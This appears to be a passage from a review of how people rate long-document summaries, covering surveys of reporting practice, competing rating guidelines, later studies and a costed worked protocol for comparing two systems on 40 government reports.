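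A similar saving would be worth more with long sources, because raters wouldn't have to read the documents that the rule left out. Using 29% fewer documents would lower the total cost by about 29%, whereas judging half the units lowers it by only 20% in the worked example with one summary per story. But the news articles were short, and the rules that use a metric work only if the metric is good enough. In the translation test, selecting with metrics that only compare words was no better than selecting at random. The standard metrics that Wang and colleagues tested would probably be poor guides for choosing stories, because they didn't distinguish better model-written summaries from worse ones. Zouhar and colleagues had a language model score the news summaries, and a current model might also do well enough on longer texts.

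Some documents also cost more to rate than others. In the translation data, texts that were difficult for the systems tended to take people longer to evaluate, so a rule that favors difficult documents could use up the budget on a few of them. Zouhar and colleagues therefore also tested a version that estimates each document's usefulness and cost, then looks for the set with the highest total usefulness that fits the budget. Accounting for cost would matter a lot for books. Those in the study by Kim and colleagues ranged from about 50,000 to 244,000 tokens, so the longest would take nearly five times as long to read as the shortest.

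Choosing documents in advance can also make a comparison unfair. If researchers pick the documents on which one system did worst, that system will look worse than it would on a random selection. Zouhar and colleagues advise against the difficulty rule for this reason and because difficult texts take longer to rate. The other rules select documents that help to rank systems rather than typical ones, so a faithfulness score of 80% on the chosen documents may be a poor estimate of how faithful the system usually is, even if the ranking is right.

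## Published guidelines and whether studies follow them

Krishna and colleagues surveyed 162 papers from between 2018 and 2022 that used at least one dataset of long summaries, and found that 73% included no human ratings of long summaries. In 101 of the papers, nobody rated any summaries, and in another 17, people rated only short ones from other datasets.

In the other 44 papers, raters mostly judged whole summaries, either by scoring them on a scale (24 papers) or by choosing between two (13). More than one rater judged each summary in 33 papers, but only 12 reported how well the raters agreed. Only 9 published their instructions or rating screen, and 11 gave no details about who the raters were. Most papers covered fewer than 50 summaries, and only 12 included any statistical analysis.

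Only 2 of the 44 studies released their raw ratings. When Krishna and colleagues wanted to reuse existing coarse ratings of biomedical summaries, they emailed researchers who had collected some. Those who replied cited lost access and compliance problems, so Krishna's team had to pay for new ratings.

### Reporting from 2023 to 2025

Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, surveyed human evaluation of model-written text more broadly. They started with 9,172 papers from the main language-processing conferences of 2023 to 2025. They used keywords and three language models to pick out 1,891 in which people appeared to judge free-form text written by a model. They analyzed 284 of these by hand, all from 2024 and 2025, and had a language model label the rest. Only 26 of the 284 were about summarization.

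The survey checked each paper for 20 details that other researchers would need to understand or repeat the evaluation. The percentages are for the papers analyzed by hand.

| Group | What the paper reports | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Qualities that raters judged | 98% |
| Task | Reasons for the choice of qualities or method | 52% |
| Task | Earlier work that supports the choice | 26% |
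| Task | Instructions to raters | 52% |
| Design | Number of items rated | 85% |
| Design | Number of raters | 77% |
| Design | Where the raters came from | 35% |
| Design | Pay | 29% |
| Design | Rating screen or its code | 28% |
| Design | Steps to ensure quality, such as training | 22% |
| Design | Rules for admitting raters | 14% |
| Design | Ethics review | 11% |
| Design | Power analysis (a calculation of how many items the study needs) | 0% |
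| Analysis | Raters' background | 71% |
| Analysis | Agreement between raters | 46% |
| Analysis | How the researchers resolved disagreements | 30% |
| Analysis | Limitations of the human evaluation | 18% |
| Analysis | Number of items behind the agreement figure | 17% |
| Analysis | Standard errors, standard deviations or confidence intervals | 10% |
| Analysis | Removal of poor-quality ratings | 6% |

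A paper got credit for a detail if it gave any information about it. The median paper still reported 7 of the 20 details, and only five papers reported more than 13. Mei and colleagues would expect most studies to report 15 or 16, since some details don't apply to every design.

The list covers all kinds of generated text, so it omits some details that matter for long sources. A paper could meet all 20 criteria without releasing its ratings or stating how much of the source the raters read or how long they took.

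Mei and colleagues recommend that papers report at least the core details, and that researchers choose qualities, scales and procedures that suit their study and explain the choice. They also recommend holding human ratings to a higher standard now that researchers increasingly use them to test AI judges.

The paper includes a sample paragraph about its own survey to show that good reporting needn't take much space. The paragraph gives 73% agreement and a kappa of 0.54 for the yes-or-no questions, but the methods section gives 81% and 0.51. Either version would earn full credit for reporting agreement under the survey's rules.

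### Whether reporting has improved

Reporting seems to have changed little between 2023 and 2025, but errors in the language model's labels could hide a modest improvement. The model was right 78% of the time about whether a paper reported agreement. If it was equally accurate for papers that did and didn't, a true rise of 10 percentage points would have appeared as a rise of less than 6. The model was right only half the time about whether a paper included its instructions, so those labels can't show a trend.

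Human evaluation became less common in 2025. Based on the survey's counts, people judged the output in 61% of papers on free-form text in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 43% in 2025. The number of papers on free-form text more than doubled in 2025, and many researchers now use AI judges.

A comparison with the earlier survey by Krishna and colleagues doesn't clearly show whether reporting has improved since 2022. Among papers with more than one rater, 36% (12 of 33) reported agreement between raters in the earlier survey and 51% in the later one, but with only 33 papers, the true earlier rate could easily have been anywhere from 22% to 53%. The share reporting statistics was 27% in the earlier survey and 10% in the later one, but the earlier survey counted any statistical analysis, while the later one counted only measures such as confidence intervals.

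The surveys also cover different papers. Krishna and colleagues included preprints and looked only at long summaries, while Mei and colleagues looked only at conference papers, mostly about other tasks. Mei and colleagues have no figure to compare with the 73% of papers that lacked human ratings, because all 284 papers in their survey had to include human evaluation.

### What the guidelines recommend

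Three papers offer guidelines on how to collect ratings, and Mei and colleagues' criteria cover what to publish about them.

| Decision | Krishna and colleagues | Subbiah and colleagues | Bologna and colleagues | Mei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Clauses or other small units | Sentences or claims, if false alarms are costly | Sentences for correctness, whole answers for relevance | Any, with reasons |
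| Share rated | A random subset, such as half, to save work | No advice | About three sentences per answer | Report the number of items and any power analysis |
| Reading | The whole source | No advice | No source to read | Not covered |
| Aids | Don't rely on highlights alone | AI-suggested errors, with a review of the raters' objections | AI judges only as a supplement to experts | Show the rating screen |
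| Raters | Freelancers or experts who know the field | Avoid Mechanical Turk | No advice, though the study used physicians | Report recruitment, background and pay |
| Number of protocols | One | Several, with different raters, merged | Depends on the quality judged | Not covered |
| Reporting | Not in the three recommendations | Results with both the original and merged labels | No advice | 20 criteria |

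The guidelines disagree most clearly on how many protocols to use. Krishna and colleagues recommend a single fine-grained protocol because it gives more consistent scores. Subbiah and colleagues also favor fine-grained ratings when avoiding false alarms is important, but they recommend merging several protocols because they found that any single one misses errors.

The better choice depends on what the ratings are for. Missed errors do little harm if researchers only want to rank two systems and raters miss errors equally often in both. They matter a lot when researchers are deciding which summaries to publish or building a test for AI judges.

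Merging protocols is also much cheaper for short sources. For their Reddit stories, Subbiah and colleagues paid each sentence rater $100 in total, and the expert ratings took about ten hours. With a 50-page report, each additional group of raters has to read all 50 pages.

Rating only a sample of a summary's units also conflicts with the aim of finding every error. The advice on AI help is easier to reconcile. Krishna and colleagues worry that highlights could bias raters, while Subbiah and colleagues use AI suggestions to find errors that people would otherwise miss. Researchers can follow both by using unaided ratings to compare systems and having a separate group check the AI's suggestions.

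### The evidence behind the guidelines

Little of the evidence comes from very long documents. Even the stories in Krishna and colleagues' experiments averaged only about 5,200 words. Their advice to read the whole source rests mainly on the opinions of five raters. The ratings that support fine-grained evaluation came from people who had been told only to skim the source or search it for keywords if the highlights didn't help.

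Subbiah and colleagues' comparison of protocols used very short source documents, and Bologna and colleagues' randomized experiment used no source documents. Mei and colleagues drew their criteria from research on reproducibility. Their survey shows how often papers meet the criteria, but not whether papers that meet more of them have more accurate ratings.

### What later studies adopted

Neither survey shows how many researchers have followed these guidelines. Krishna and colleagues' survey predates them, and Mei and colleagues didn't record whether raters judged whole texts or parts. Individual studies suggest that researchers have adopted fine-grained ratings more widely than unit sampling.

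Kim and colleagues split book summaries into claims, citing LongEval as a model. Their raters had read the whole books and judged every claim. Zhou and colleagues also had people rate individual claims, but showed them retrieved passages instead of the full financial reports.

*UniSumEval* (2024) applied fine-grained ratings to omissions as well as faithfulness. Several language models drafted lists of key facts from each source, and people kept the facts that were correct, relevant and important. They matched each one to the summary sentences that contained it. The share of facts with a match measures how complete the summary is, and calculating it doesn't require a human-written summary.

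Bishop and colleagues adopted both fine-grained ratings and sampling. They cite LongEval for their yes-or-no judgments, and their experts rated three sentences per summary, about a third of the average biomedical summary and just over a quarter of the average ArXiv one. This may be too few, since LongEval's fine-grained ratings of biomedical summaries lost their advantage when only 30% of each summary was rated. Showing the experts only excerpts also went against LongEval's advice on reading.

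Other studies asked raters to read the full document but not to give fine-grained ratings of faithfulness. *LCFO* (Costa-jussà, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) based its guidelines partly on LongEval. Its raters read documents of about 5,000 words, using software that paired each paragraph with the matching part of the summary. They then scored the whole summary from 0 to 4 on faithfulness, coverage, conciseness and readability.

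Costa-jussà and colleagues also used a fine-grained method for coverage. The people who wrote the reference summaries had prepared 13 to 15 questions about each document, and raters marked whether the summary contained the answer to each one. An answer counted if the summary stated, heavily implied or logically entailed it. LongEval uses nearly the same wording for faithfulness, but applies it to the source instead of the summary.

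*FENICE* (2024) cites LongEval as basic guidance for the field. Its annotators read narratives averaging 664 sentences to judge whether the summaries were factual.

Coarse ratings remain common. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) had people choose between two summaries at a time and reported an alpha of 0.784. In *VoxSumm* (2026), raters listened to an entire spoken news article and then scored a summary on four scales, mostly from 1 to 5. They received $100 each, and the study covered 100 summaries. If each rater judged all 100 and every summary had a different recording, six minutes of audio per summary would reduce the pay to $10 an hour, before counting the time spent rating. A fixed payment gives raters a reason to skip some of the audio.

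Liu and colleagues kept scales from 1 to 5 in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, probably in part because their study was so large. Three raters scored six summaries for each of 1,820 samples, for a total of 32,760 ratings of whole summaries. At 20 units per summary, rating each unit separately would have required about 655,000 judgments, or roughly 7,500 hours at 41 seconds each.

Their reporting is much better than average. They published the full instructions, the entrance test and the agreement for each quality in each dataset. But their instructions for people never included reading the whole source, whereas in the prompt they told the AI judges to read it carefully before evaluating any summary.

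### A protocol for 40 government reports

Suppose a parliamentary library wants to know which of two systems writes more faithful summaries of government reports, and whether either leaves out too much. It chooses 40 reports at random and has both systems summarize each one. If the reports are typical of the GovReport dataset, each has about 7,550 words and takes 32 minutes to read. Each summary has about 550 words, or roughly 50 clauses.

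| Decision | Choice | Guideline behind it | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 40 reports, each summarized by both systems | Mei and colleagues' criterion on power analysis | The calculation and how the library chose the reports |
| Raters | Three freelancers who know policy documents and score at least 85% on a test with planted errors | Krishna and colleagues, Subbiah and colleagues | Recruitment, background, pay, test results and any ethics review |
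| Instructions | A written guide with rules for implied statements and outside knowledge, tested on three other reports | Bologna and colleagues | The full guide and any changes after the test |
| Reading | Raters read the whole report, then see both anonymous summaries in random order | Krishna and colleagues | Time spent reading |
| Unit | Clauses, highlighted within the summary and marked supported or unsupported | Krishna and colleagues | How the library split the summaries |
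| Share rated | A different random half for each rater, but every clause for ten randomly chosen reports | Krishna and colleagues | The share and how the library drew it |
| Aids | Keyword search only | Krishna and colleagues | A picture of the rating screen |
| Omissions | 15 questions per report, written by someone who hasn't seen the summaries | Bologna and colleagues' suggestion of a checklist, in the form Costa-jussà and colleagues used | The questions and their author's background |
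| Missed errors | Three new raters check the same ten reports with AI-suggested errors, and an expert reviews their objections | Subbiah and colleagues | Errors that only one group found, and objections the expert rejected |
| Analysis | The average difference between the systems, with a confidence interval | Mei and colleagues | Agreement and the number of units behind it, discarded ratings, limitations, and the raw ratings |

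The power analysis can reuse the variances from the earlier example of dividing a budget. If the difference in quality between the two summaries of a report has a standard deviation of 15 points, and a single judgment has one of 30, the standard error of the average difference between the systems is about

√(15²/40 + 2 × 30²/(40 × 3 × 25)) ≈ 2.5 points

The study then has about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 7 points (2.8 standard errors). If the library wants to detect a difference of 3 points, it needs more reports.

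Raters who each judge a random half of a summary still share enough clauses to measure agreement. Two random halves have a quarter of the summary's clauses in common on average. Each pair of raters therefore shares about 750 clauses from the 30 half-rated reports and another 1,000 from the ten fully rated ones. The library can compute percent agreement, Fleiss' kappa and Randolph's kappa for these clauses.

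At 41 seconds per clause, the three main raters need about 149 hours for reading and judging. The additional group, which looks for missed errors, needs about 36 hours if each summary takes 20 minutes to check. At $20 an hour, the total is $3,700. Having the main raters judge every clause, without the additional group, would cost $4,000, so the savings from sampling clauses cover the cost of looking for missed errors.

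The questions about omissions would add about $1,500 if writing them takes 90 minutes per report, including reading the report, and each rater needs four minutes per summary to answer them. Hiring, training and the expert's review would cost extra. The library should pay raters by the hour, as Krishna and colleagues did, so that they don't lose money by reading carefully.

The additional group also shows whether the main raters missed more errors in one system's summaries than in the other's. Suppose it finds 4 more real errors in the first system's ten summaries and 15 more in the second's. If each error affects one of the 500 clauses per system, the first system's score on those reports falls by 0.8 points and the second's by 3. That 2.2-point difference could change which system scores higher in a close comparison, so the library should publish the scores before and after the check.
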